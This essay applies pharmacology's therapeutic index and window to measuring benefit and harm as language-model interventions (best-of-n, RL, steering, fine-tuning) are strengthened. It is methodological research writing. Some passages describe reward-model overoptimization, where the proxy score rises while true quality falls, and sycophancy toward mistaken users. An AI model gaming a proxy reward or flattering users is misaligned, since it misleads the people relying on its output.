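# Dose Axes for AI Behavior: Can a Therapeutic Window Be Defined and Measured?

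## What a therapeutic window is in pharmacology

A drug that relieves an illness at a small dose may poison the patient at a large one. Pharmacologists express the distance between the two doses as a number, the therapeutic index. The range of doses that do enough good without too much harm is the therapeutic window. Some of the methods developers use to change an AI model's behavior seem to follow the same pattern, improving the model in small amounts and damaging it in large ones. Whether the distance between improvement and damage can also be stated as a number depends partly on what the therapeutic index means in pharmacology, where it is less precise than its name suggests.

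### The dose-response curve

The index comes from the dose-response curve, which plots the dose on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the measured effect on the vertical axis. The curve is typically S-shaped, almost flat at low doses, then rising, then flat again at a ceiling. Farinde's *Dose-Response Relationships* describes the curve by its position along the dose axis, its maximum height and its slope. The position shows the drug's potency, which is how little of it is needed to produce a given effect, and the height shows its efficacy, which is the largest effect it can produce at any dose.

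People often confuse potency with efficacy. Ezzine, Gale and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, explain the difference with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A reaches half its maximum effect at a lower concentration than drug B does, so A is more potent, but B has the higher maximum. A patient who needs a large effect may need B, since no amount of A will produce it. Potency alone doesn't affect the therapeutic index. If a chemist makes a drug ten times as potent for both benefit and harm, the effective and harmful doses both fall tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

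In a graded curve, the vertical axis shows the size of an effect, such as the fall in blood pressure. In a quantal curve, it shows the share of subjects in whom a yes-or-no effect occurs. Pharmacologists use ED50 for the dose at the midpoint of either curve. IUPAC's *median effective dose* (2014), an entry in the international chemistry union's compendium of terms, defines it as the dose expected to produce either an effect in 50% of test organisms or a half-maximal effect in a biological system.

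A drug's graded and quantal ED50s can differ greatly, and one can exist without the other. Suppose a weak drug lowers blood pressure by at most two points. Its graded ED50 is the dose that lowers pressure by one point. If a "response" means a fall of ten points, the drug has no quantal ED50, because no dose produces that response in half the patients. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a paper on statistical software for fitting dose-response curves, makes a related distinction. It describes effective doses defined relative to the curve's own upper and lower limits as suited mostly to continuous responses, and those defined on the full probability scale, from 0 to 1, as usually more relevant for yes-or-no responses.

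A threshold turns graded data into quantal data. The Canadian Society of Pharmacology and Therapeutics' *Quantal Dose Response Curve* uses the example of glimepiride, a diabetes drug. If a patient counts as a responder when blood glucose falls by 1 mmol/L, the ED50 is the dose at which half the patients respond. A threshold of 2 mmol/L would give a higher ED50 for the same patients. The choice of endpoint matters just as much. Deranged Physiology's *Therapeutic index, ED50, TD50 and LD50*, a teaching page for intensive care trainees, notes that an antibiotic can be said to work when it clears bacteria from the blood, when the infection resolves, or when the bacteria stop growing, and that investigators who choose different endpoints may report completely different ED50s for the same drug.

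### The index and the window

The classical therapeutic index is quantal. It needs a second curve, for harm, whose midpoint is the TD50: the dose at which half the subjects show some specified toxic effect. The index is then

$$\text{therapeutic index} = \frac{TD_{50}}{ED_{50}}$$

UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* gives the example of a drug with an ED50 of 20 mg and a TD50 of 200 mg, which has a therapeutic index of 10. The index is a ratio of two doses, so it has no units. This is much of its appeal, because it lets researchers compare drugs whose doses differ a thousandfold.

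Several ratios are called the therapeutic index. Animal studies have often used the median lethal dose (LD50) as the numerator. Farinde divides the minimum toxic concentration by the median effective concentration. Holt (2023), in *Therapeutic index*, prefers a graded version, which divides the dose that causes half of the maximal toxic response by the dose that causes half of the maximal benefit, and gives an example of a drug for which this ratio is 70. Holt counts a side effect as toxicity only if it is serious enough to require an immediate dose reduction or an end to treatment. Counting milder side effects would lower the same drug's index. Deranged Physiology concludes that one can calculate an infinite number of indices for any drug, so comparisons between drugs are unreliable. This seems right, except for comparisons that use fixed endpoints.

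The therapeutic window is a range of doses. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* describes it as the doses that provide effective therapy and avoid serious adverse effects. Unlike the ratio of medians, a window therefore requires a judgment about how many untreated patients and how many harmed patients are acceptable. One textbook definition puts the window between the minimum therapeutic dose and the minimum toxic dose. Deranged Physiology objects that this definition doesn't specify what counts as a minimum, since a toxic effect in 1% of patients and one in 10% would set very different limits.

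### Dose and exposure

The dose in milligrams is only a rough guide to how much drug reaches the tissues. Farinde notes that the concentration at the site of action controls the effect, and the relationship between dose and concentration is complicated. Two patients who take the same tablet can end up with different blood levels because their weight or metabolism differs. The speed of delivery also matters. According to Deranged Physiology, a rapid injection of the epilepsy drug phenytoin may kill, while the same amount given slowly may have no toxic effect. Comparing the doses of two drugs by mass can also understate the difference in the number of molecules. The licensed dose of brolucizumab, which doctors inject into the eye, is 6 mg, 12 times the usual 0.5 mg dose of its relative ranibizumab. Because brolucizumab's molecules are lighter, its dose contains about 22 times as many of them,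 according to Ezzine and colleagues.

Drug developers usually compute the therapeutic index from exposure, the drug's concentration in the blood over time. They divide the highest exposure that causes no toxicity by the exposure that produces the desired effect. Two common measures of exposure are the peak concentration and the area under the curve of concentration against time. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, an article on the heart drug flecainide, calls the ratio of LD50 to ED50 an "academic" definition, easy to apply in animal experiments but open to varying interpretations in the clinic. It adds that for most drugs, the recommended dose keeps both measures of exposure well above the minimum therapeutic level and well below the toxic level.

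### When the index is narrow

For some drugs, the two levels are close together. The FDA calls these narrow therapeutic index drugs, and small differences in their dose or blood concentration may lead to life-threatening side effects, significant disability, or treatment failure. The agency gives warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine as examples. Too low a dose can be as dangerous as too high a dose. For example, a transplant patient who receives too little tacrolimus, an immunosuppressant, risks losing the organ.

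Sources differ on what counts as a narrow therapeutic index. The 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Criteria and evidence to assess actual or potential bioequivalence problems*, gave the example of a less than twofold difference between LD50 and ED50. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria*, a review of which drugs most need individual dosing, reports cut-offs of 2 or 3 in the literature and treats an index above 10 as large. In the talk *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, Jiang, an FDA scientist speaking in a personal capacity, estimates the ratio of toxic to effective levels at about 2 for tacrolimus, 2.5 for carbamazepine and 2.7 for phenytoin, and counts all three as narrow. Lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, has a ratio of 10 and does not count as narrow.

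The ratio is only one criterion in that classification. Jiang also considers whether too low a concentration leads to serious failure, whether doctors monitor blood levels, whether they adjust the dose in small steps (typically under 20%), and how much exposure varies when the same person takes the same drug again. That variation is generally below 30% for narrow-index drugs, which helps explain why doctors can use them, since a small window is workable if the same dose produces similar exposure each time. Consistency between patients is less certain. Farinde describes the index as a property of a drug in a population and says it shifts with age, pregnancy and kidney function.

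### Why the ratio of medians can mislead

Two drugs can have the same index and very different risks, because the index contains nothing but the midpoints of the curves. A common formula for an S-shaped curve, the Hill equation, makes this easy to check. It gives the share of cases affected at dose $D$ as

$$\frac{D^h}{D^h + D_{50}^h}$$

where $D_{50}$ is the midpoint (the ED50 or the TD50) and $h$, the Hill slope, sets the steepness. Suppose that ED50 is 10 and TD50 is 100, in any unit. The index is 10 whatever the slope. The shares at particular doses are another matter:

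| Dose | Benefit, slope 4 | Harm, slope 4 | Benefit, slope 2 | Harm, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 50% | 1% |
| 31.6 | 99% | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

With a slope of 4, a dose just under 32 helps 99% of cases and harms 1%. With a slope of 2, helping 99% of cases takes a dose of almost 100, which harms 50%.

Toxicologists have a stricter ratio, the margin of safety, which UC Davis gives as TD1/ED99, the dose that harms 1% of the population divided by the dose that helps 99%. For the steep pair of curves it is about 31.7/31.5, or 1.0. For the shallow pair it is about 10/99.5, or 0.1, so 1% of the population is harmed at a tenth of the dose that helps 99%. When both curves have the same slope $h$, the margin equals the index divided by $99^{2/h}$. A margin of 1 therefore requires an index of 99 if the slope is 2, and 9,801 if the slope is 1.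 An index of 10 can be comfortable or quite bad, depending on the slopes.

Textbooks tend to draw the curves for benefit and harm as parallel lines, but Deranged Physiology says there is no scientific reason for the slopes to match. It illustrates this with two drugs that have the same therapeutic index. The first kills about 10% of patients at its ED50 and about 80% at the dose that works for everyone. The second kills nobody at its ED50 but quickly becomes lethal as the dose rises.

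The margin of safety also has limitations. No dose of some drugs works in 99% of patients, so those drugs have no ED99. A mild rash in 1% of patients may be too trivial to limit the dose. The tails of a curve are also harder to estimate than its middle, because measuring a harm that occurs in one patient in a hundred takes hundreds of patients. For some harms, no ratio of doses is a useful measure of safety. A severe allergic reaction can follow a tiny amount of a drug in a susceptible person and never occur in anyone else, so a TD50 for that reaction is not meaningful. A one-year trial would not detect cancers that take decades to develop.

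### Three interventions on AI models

The AI models here are language models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

Developers can change what such a model writes by optimizing it against a reward model, a second model trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better and used to score new answers. They can have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n), or use reinforcement learning to adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the quality people want (the gold reward). Gentle selection tends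 to raise both rewards. As selection gets harder, the winning answers are increasingly those whose scores are too high, so the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls.

A common measure of how far this process has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the changed model's output probabilities with those of the reference model, the one before the intervention. For each possible output, we divide the new probability by the old one and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, and is measured in nats. If the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the changed model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be 0 if nothing had changed, and ln 2, or about 0.69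 nats, if the changed model always answered "yes". The divergence grows much larger when the changed model often gives outputs that used to be rare. If the reference model had answered "yes" only 1% of the time and the changed model always did, the divergence would be about 4.6 nats.

Steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that is associated with a trait, such as politeness or a readiness to refuse requests. They often find it by taking the average activations on texts that show the trait and subtracting the average on texts that do not. They then multiply this direction, a vector, by a number called the steering coefficient and add the result to the activations while the model writes. A small coefficient may shift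 the tone of an answer, and a large one can reduce the text to repetition or nonsense. Setting the coefficient back to zero immediately restores the original model.

Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to a model. Developers continue its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions with good answers, so that its weights shift toward producing similar text. The amount of training can mean the number of examples, the number of passes through them, or the number of updates to the weights. Some training teaches the task, but more may erode other abilities or introduce habits the developers never intended. Two runs with the same number of updates can change a model by very different amounts, because developers also choose how large each update is. A count of updates is therefore more like the milligrams in a tablet than the concentration in the blood.

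## Choosing a dose axis: the tests a candidate must pass

A count of updates, a KL divergence and a steering coefficient all rise as an intervention gets stronger. A researcher could plot benefit and harm against any of them and get curves much like a pharmacologist's. Dividing one dose by another is a bigger step. With drugs nobody worries about it, because the dose is a mass, and it makes sense to say that one mass is twice another. A dose axis for an AI model is a variable that measures how much of an intervention the model has received, and it should pass five tests:

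1. Developers can set it or measure it without looking at the outcome.
2. It has a true zero and a unit, so that one dose can be twice another.
3. Benefit and harm both change along it.
4. Equal doses that reach the model by different routes have similar effects.
5. The unit means the same thing in another model.

A therapeutic window requires only an axis that is independent of the outcome and along which both effects change. A therapeutic index also requires the axis to have a zero and a unit. The tests about routes and other models show how widely the window or index applies. A variable that fails them can still give a sound index for one method applied to one model.

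### What the tests rule out

A dose measure that depends on the outcome makes the results circular. For example, if a team defined the dose as the damage to a model's general abilities, harm would rise with dose by definition. Proxy reward has nearly the same problem, because it is already a rough measure of benefit. KL divergence is safer because computing it requires only the outputs' probabilities, not a judgment of whether the outputs are good.

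Both effects must change along the axis because the index divides a dose from one curve by a dose from the other. The share of flawed examples in a fine-tuning set, such as medical questions with wrong answers, fails this test. Raising the share may do more and more harm, in which case it has a TD50, but wrong answers do no good at any dose, so there is no ED50. Flawed data are a contaminant, so it makes more sense to ask how much of them is tolerable. The zero of this axis is also odd, because a model trained on 0% flawed data has still been fine-tuned on clean data and therefore differs from the reference model.

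How a drug is given matters, as with fast and slow injections of phenytoin. Similarly, best-of-n and reinforcement learning are two routes to answers that score higher on the same reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between them.

A change of substance is easily mistaken for a change of route. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four language models toward and away from seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and added random vectors of the same length as a control. Across 109 chosen settings, the real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones barely shifted it. This doesn't count against vector length as a dose axis, because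 a random vector is a different substance. Steering the same behavior at a different layer is closer to a change of route. Those results are more of a problem for vector length, because at equal strength Raj found much larger side effects on other behaviors at one depth than at the rest.

To pass the test about other models, a dose axis needs a common unit, but the ED50 can differ between models. A milligram is the same amount in a mouse and in a person, although the mouse needs far fewer of them. The raw steering coefficient fails this test because the typical size of the activations varies with depth and architecture, as Raj points out. A coefficient of 1 may therefore be a small change in one model and a large one in another.

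### Why a ratio depends on the scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the usual classification of measurement scales. According to *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scale's type depends on how its numbers can be changed without losing information about the world. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only an order, so any relabeling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or kilograms, has a true zero, and only its unit can be changed. *Representational Measurement Theory*, by Luce and Suppes, gives the example of age, which can be counted in years or months. Birth fixes the zero, so the ratio of two people's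 ages is the same in either unit.

The therapeutic index needs a ratio scale. Call the effective dose $E$ and the toxic dose $T$. A change of unit multiplies every dose by some constant $a$, which cancels:

$$\frac{aT}{aE} = \frac{T}{E}$$

A non-linear relabeling of the doses changes the index. If we replace every dose with its square root, the index becomes $\sqrt{T/E}$, so an index of 4 turns into 2 even though no patient or model responds differently. If we replace every dose with its logarithm, the index becomes $\log T / \log E$, which depends on the unit. For doses of 10 mg and 40 mg it is 1.6, but for the same doses in micrograms (10,000 and 40,000) it is 1.15. Pharmacologists can still draw their curves on a logarithmic axis because they convert the readings back to doses before they divide.

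Relabeling the doses without changing their order leaves the same doses inside the therapeutic window, so an ordinal scale is enough for a rule such as "stop before this point".

For AI interventions the choice of scale is a live problem, because researchers use several non-linear relabelings of the same quantity. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling directly from n:

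$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

They then use its square root as the working axis, on the ground that KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Suppose that with reward model A, half the cases show the benefit at n = 10 and half show the harm at n = 1,000. With reward model B, the corresponding values are 1,000 and 100,000. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is not:

| Axis | Index with reward model A | Index with reward model B |
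|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Square root of KL divergence | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The two reward models leave equal room for error when dose is measured in n, but A leaves more than twice as much as B when dose is measured in KL divergence. An index for best-of-n is therefore incomplete unless its axis is stated, and even the ranking of two interventions can depend on the axis.

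### Which scale adds up

Drug doses avoid this problem because masses add. Two 10 mg tablets contain 20 mg, but if we relabeled each mass by its square root, the numbers would no longer add. According to Luce and Suppes, if combining two things corresponds to adding their numbers, and some further conditions hold, only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

The same test applies to selection. Suppose someone keeps the best of 10 answers, does this 10 times, and then keeps the best of the 10 winners. The result is the best of 100 answers. The values of n multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes ln n a better dose than n. It is also zero at n = 1, where there is no selection. The earlier objection to logarithms doesn't apply, because n is a count and has no unit to change. KL divergence is nearly additive when n is large, because the combined dose exceeds the sum of the two separate doses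 by less than one nat, however large they are. Its square root is not additive, because two equal doses combine to only about 1.4 times one of them when n is large.

With reinforcement learning, the evidence favors the square root of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps. Its square root therefore grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and they assume that it adds up over successive rounds of training. No single scale seems to be additive for both methods. The choice of scale makes a large practical difference. If KL divergence grows as the square of the steps, an index of 2 measured in steps is an index of 4 measured in KL divergence.

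### Administered and internal dose

Toxicologists divide the path from dose to exposure into finer steps. EPA's *Exposure Calculations*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists several doses that differ in how far the substance has traveled. The applied dose is the amount at a barrier such as the gut wall, the internal dose is the amount that crosses it, and the biologically effective dose is the amount that reaches the organ or tissue where the harm occurs. IPCS's *Characterization and Application of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Models in Risk Assessment*, a 2010 guide from an international program on chemical safety, argues that measures of internal dose support sounder extrapolation across studies, species, routes and dose levels. The tests about routes and other models are there for much the same reason.

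Training steps, n and the raw steering coefficient are administered doses, because a developer sets them directly. KL divergence and relative steering strength are closer to exposure. The same administered dose can lead to different exposures. When Gao and colleagues trained two models for the same number of steps, the one with 6 billion weights reached a lower KL divergence than the one with 1.2 billion.

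Raj defines relative steering strength as

$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m}{r}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, $m$ is the length of the vector it multiplies, and $r$ is the average length of the model's unsteered activations at that layer. A value of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as the activations. Within one model and layer, $m$ and $r$ are constants, so replacing $\alpha$ with $\eta$ is only a change of unit and leaves every therapeutic index as it was. The conversion helps with comparing doses between layers or models. It can't improve an index that someone has already measured at one layer.

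Neither variable corresponds exactly to concentration at the site of action. Relative steering strength measures the intervention where it enters, before the later layers have processed it. KL divergence measures the change in outputs after all the processing, which is itself a change in behavior, and it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. Researchers who report KL divergence also have to say which prompts they used and whether they measured whole answers or single words, since ten nats over a 500-word answer is only 0.02 nats per word. Measures of internal dose in toxicology need similar detail. COT, a British committee that advises on toxic chemicals, notes that such a measure relates to a particular form of the chemical, over a particular duration, and as a maximum, an average or a total.

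Internal doses are hard to assign at random. A developer can randomly give some copies of a model 100 training steps and others 1,000, but usually learns the KL divergence of a run only by measuring it. The runs that drift furthest may therefore differ in some other way. A poor reward model, for instance, might cause both more drift and more harm, which would make drift look more dangerous than it is. Doctors face the same problem when failing kidneys both raise the level of a drug in a patient's blood and make the patient sicker. It is probably best to record both doses, since the administered dose allows a fair experiment and the internal dose gives the result some chance of applying elsewhere.

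### The candidates

None of the eight main candidates passes every test without question.

| Candidate | Unit | Zero dose | Who controls it | Tests in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n in best-of-n | Answers sampled | n = 1 | Developer sets it | Zero (it is at 1, so ratios of n are not ratios of dose); routes (reinforcement learning has no n) |
| KL divergence | Nats | Same outputs as the reference model | Developer computes it from n, or measures it and stops training at a target | Routes; other models |
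| Proxy reward reached | Points on the reward model's scale | Reference model's average score | Developer measures it and can stop at a target | Independence from the outcome; unit; other models |
| Training steps | Updates to the weights | No updates | Developer sets it | Routes (updates differ in size); other models |
| Learning rate times steps | Learning rate summed over updates | No updates | Developer sets both factors | Routes (few large updates or many small ones); other models |
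| Share of flawed data | Percent of examples | 0%, which is not the reference model | Whoever assembles the data | Both effects (no benefit); zero; routes (10% of a small set or of a large one) |
| Steering coefficient | Multiples of the added vector | 0 | Developer sets it | Routes (layers); other models |
| Relative steering strength | Fraction of typical activation length | 0 | Developer sets it after measuring the activations | Routes (layers); other models |

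The learning rate controls the size of each update, so multiplying it by the number of steps corrects for one obvious difference between training runs. The zero point of the proxy reward is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change how a reward model ranks responses. Gao and colleagues therefore shift the scores so that the reference model averages 0. Steering coefficients, unlike drug doses, can be negative. Raj treats the two signs as separate interventions, each with its own limit, which is probably the right approach.

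### Why optimization pressure is not yet an axis

The table omits optimization pressure, although people often speak of it as if it were a dose. Optimization pressure is how strongly someone selects outputs or weights for a high score. Best-of-1,000 clearly applies more of it than best-of-10, but the ratio is 100 when measured in n, 4.2 in KL divergence and 3 in ln n, and the concept gives no reason to prefer one of these measures.

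The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. On his view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing pulses of light are strictly two concepts, and only experiments can justify giving them one name. *Measurement in Science* reports that most later writers rejected this as a theory of meaning. It still seems sound as a precaution. The measures of optimization pressure, for example, agree only in part. Within best-of-n, a higher n always means a higher KL divergence. The measures stop agreeing when best-of-n is compared with reinforcement learning, though Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look more alike when the proxy reward is used as the measure.

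Ernst Mach noticed a similar problem with thermometers. As different liquids warm, their rates of expansion are not proportional to each other, so two temperature intervals that are equal on one thermometer are unequal on another. Mach concluded that there was no fact about which intervals were equal until scientists chose a standard liquid. Researchers have not chosen a standard measure of optimization pressure, so a claim that harm begins at twice the pressure that produces the benefit has no definite meaning until its author specifies a measure.

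## Defining benefit and harm and computing the ratio

Once a team has chosen a dose axis, it can run a sweep by applying the intervention at several doses, counting benefits and harms at each, and reading an effective dose and a harmful dose off the two curves. The ratio of the harmful dose to the effective dose depends mostly on earlier decisions about what counts as a case, what counts as harm and how much harm is too much. A team that makes those decisions after seeing the data can choose between very different ratios.

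### An invented sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. A team steers a model to stop it from agreeing with users who are wrong. At each dose, the team tests the model on 200 new prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief and asks for advice. An answer counts as a benefit if it corrects the belief and as a harm if it adds a new factual error, so the same answer can count as both.

| Dose | Benefit | Harm |
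|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | 70% | 3% |
| 8 | 90% | 12% |
| 16 | 93% | 45% |

The ED50 lies between 2 and 4. The doses double from row to row, so it makes sense to interpolate on the logarithm of the dose. Benefit rises by 35 points between the two rows and reaches 50% after 15 of them, which puts the ED50 at 15/35 of a doubling above 2:

$$ED_{50} = 2 \times 2^{15/35} \approx 2.7$$

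The same method gives the harmful dose, once the team has said how much harm it means:

| Harm level | Dose that reaches it | Ratio to ED50 | Benefit at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 50% | above 16 | above about 5.9 | not measured |

The same data give different ratios depending on the harm threshold. With TD1 the ratio is below 1, because the model adds errors to 1% of its answers at a lower dose than it needs to correct half of the mistakes. With TD10 the intervention looks workable. With the classical TD50 it looks quite safe, but the exact ratio is unknown because the sweep stopped before harm reached 50%. A Hill curve through the last two harm figures would cross 50% at a dose of about 17, for a ratio of 6.4, but only if harm keeps rising in the same way beyond the tested doses.

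### What "50% of cases" means

In a drug trial, a case is a patient. A sweep may involve only one model, and a case could be a prompt, a single sampled answer, a training run or a user.

The same average rate of harm can mean different risks for a user who repeats a question. Suppose half of all answers at some dose are harmful. If half of the prompts always lead to harmful answers and the others never do, a user who asks one question ten times has a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If every prompt leads to a harmful answer at random half the time, the chance is 99.9%.

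Counting users instead of answers can shift the whole dose-response curve. Suppose that at some dose 1% of answers are harmful, independently of one another. Of users who read 100 answers at that dose, 63% will see at least one harmful answer. The same dose is therefore the TD1 when harm is counted per answer and the TD63 when it is counted per user.

For fine-tuning, a case may also be a whole training run. Runs that differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance details, can produce models that behave differently. If half of the runs produced a badly behaved model, a team that tested thousands of prompts on the model from a single run would find either a great deal of harm or almost none. The team could estimate that model's rate of harm precisely, but not the risk that another run would produce a badly behaved model.

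The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a team samples many answers to few prompts. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, discusses it in animal studies, where pups from one litter resemble each other and an analysis that ignores this gives intervals that are too narrow. A standard correction divides the number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With 30 prompts, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 144 independent ones.

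The prompts need a stated source too, such as a random sample of real requests. Prompts written to provoke harm will usually give a lower TD50 than ordinary ones. If the TD50 comes from those prompts and the ED50 from ordinary ones, their ratio reflects the difference in prompts as well as the difference between harm and benefit.

### Fixing the endpoints and their levels

The verdict in the invented sweep depended on the harm level, so the team should fix that level before it collects data. In toxicology, More and colleagues advise assessors to set the level for a graded effect, such as a loss of body weight, by using one that experts have already established, or else to justify one on biological grounds. If nobody can defend any level, assessors shouldn't use that effect to set a safe intake.

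For yes-or-no effects, the usual level is 10%. More and colleagues defend it partly because 10% is about the smallest increase that most animal studies can detect. That reason hardly applies to AI models, since a team can often run thousands of prompts, and 10% would be an alarmingly high rate for many harms. According to COT's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, British toxicologists who discussed a draft of the European guidance made the related criticism that its advice on modelling took more account of statistical issues than of the underlying biology.

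The level also has to allow for harm that the reference model already does. More and colleagues prefer a measure called extra risk, which counts only the cases that were unharmed to begin with. If $p(D)$ is the share of cases with the harm at dose $D$, then

$$\text{extra risk} = \frac{p(D) - p(0)}{1 - p(0)}$$

Suppose the reference model makes a factual error in 20% of its answers. An extra risk of 10% then means errors in 28% of answers. Without the correction, the model would already exceed the 10% threshold for the TD10 at zero dose. The correction also removes some grader error. If a human or automated grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers, those false flags will also appear at zero dose.

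Benefit and harm should be separate measurements. If the team had defined harm as "fails to correct the user", the harm curve would have been the benefit curve inverted, and the ratio would have added no information. When there are several harms, each has its own TD10. The simplest rule is to use the lowest, but More and colleagues warn against applying it mechanically. Their lowest value is the lower bound of an uncertainty interval, which can be low because the harm occurs at low doses or because the data are poor.

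### Choosing doses and controls

The doses should start below the ED50 and end above the harmful dose. Spacing them by a constant factor helps because nobody knows in advance where the curves will rise. A pilot with a few prompts at widely spaced doses can locate the range where they do. More and colleagues say that their standard four-parameter curves need at least four doses, including zero, unless earlier studies supply some of the missing information. They also describe a common failure in which every dose above zero gives roughly the maximum effect, so the curve rises somewhere below the lowest nonzero dose and the data can't be used to determine where.

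The zero dose needs its own fresh run. Suppose the team collected prompts on which the reference model once failed to correct the user. Language models sample their answers at random, so some answers would be good on a second try even without steering, and the team might credit that improvement to a low dose.

A second control separates the effects of a specific intervention from the effects of disturbing the model at all. For steering, the control can be a random vector of the same length, which Raj used. For fine-tuning, it can be the same amount of training on neutral examples. If the control does as much harm as the real intervention, changing the direction or the data is unlikely to help, and the team will have to reduce the dose.

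### Fitting the curves

Interpolation uses only the two doses on either side of the level, while a fitted curve uses all of them. This makes the curve steadier in the middle, but it can mislead in the tails. In the invented sweep, a Hill curve through the harm figures at doses 2 and 4 puts the dose that harms one case in a thousand at about 0.5, while one through the figures at 8 and 16 puts it at about 1.2. The data can't show which estimate is better, because 200 prompts per dose are too few to estimate a rate of 0.1% reliably. To account for uncertainty about the curve's shape, More and colleagues fit eight kinds of curve to yes-or-no data and average them, giving more weight to those that fit better. This helps within the range of the data, and they advise choosing a harm level that the experiment reached.

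Software can also report the wrong midpoint. If the midpoint is defined relative to the curve's own limits, as in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, and harm levels off at 6% of prompts, the midpoint is the dose that causes harm on 3% of prompts. A team that reports this dose as the TD50 greatly overstates the harm, because readers will take it as the dose that causes harm on 50%. A fitted midpoint may also be an artifact of the curve that doesn't correspond to any change in the model's behavior.

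### An interval for the ratio

Both doses in the ratio are estimates, so the ratio needs a confidence interval. Fieller's method can provide one, and *Ratios* (2007), a short guide to confidence limits, explains it with a drawing. The estimated effective dose is plotted on the horizontal axis and the harmful dose on the vertical axis, with an ellipse around the point to show the uncertainty in both. The limits of the ratio are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, the effective dose might be zero and the limits become unbounded. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) tracks how often the confidence sets were bounded in 1,000 simulations. In a dose sweep, unbounded limits are a risk when the lowest dose already helps more than half of the cases, because the ED50 could then be anywhere below it.

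The bootstrap is easier to apply to a whole sweep. The team draws 200 prompts at random, allowing repeats, from the 200 it used at each dose, and recomputes the ratio. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. In simulations with 500 subjects, *Ratios* found that a bootstrap gave practically the same results as Fieller's method. If several answers come from one prompt, the team should resample prompts and keep each prompt's answers together.

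For the invented sweep, the TD10 ratio is 2.5, with a rough uncertainty range of about 2 to 3.2. The TD1 ratio is much less certain. The conclusion that harm begins before the benefit does depends on harmful answers to only two of 200 prompts. That 1% rate is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true TD1 could be anywhere from below 1 to almost 4, and the ratio anywhere from below 0.4 to nearly 1.5.

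When the sweep stops too early, at dose 16, harm at that dose stays below 50% in about nine out of ten bootstrap resamples, so those resamples have no TD50. If a program drops them, the remaining resamples give a typical ratio slightly below 5.9, although the data as a whole put it above 5.9. The program should record the missing TD50s as "above 16".

### The highest dose with no significant harm

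Instead of choosing a harm level, a team might look for the highest dose at which a statistical test finds no significant harm. Toxicologists used this dose, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), for decades. The method's weakness is that small studies find fewer significant harms.

In the invented sweep, with 200 prompts per dose, the six harms at dose 4 are significantly more than the zero harms at dose 0 (in a one-sided test at the 5% level), but the two harms at dose 2 are not, so the NOAEL is 2. With only 20 prompts per dose, the team would need at least five harms at a dose to reach significance. At dose 8, where the true harm rate is 12%, it would see fewer than five about nine times in ten, so the NOAEL would usually be 8. The ratio of NOAEL to ED50 would then rise from 0.74 to 3, and the intervention would look four times as safe only because the team tested fewer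 prompts.

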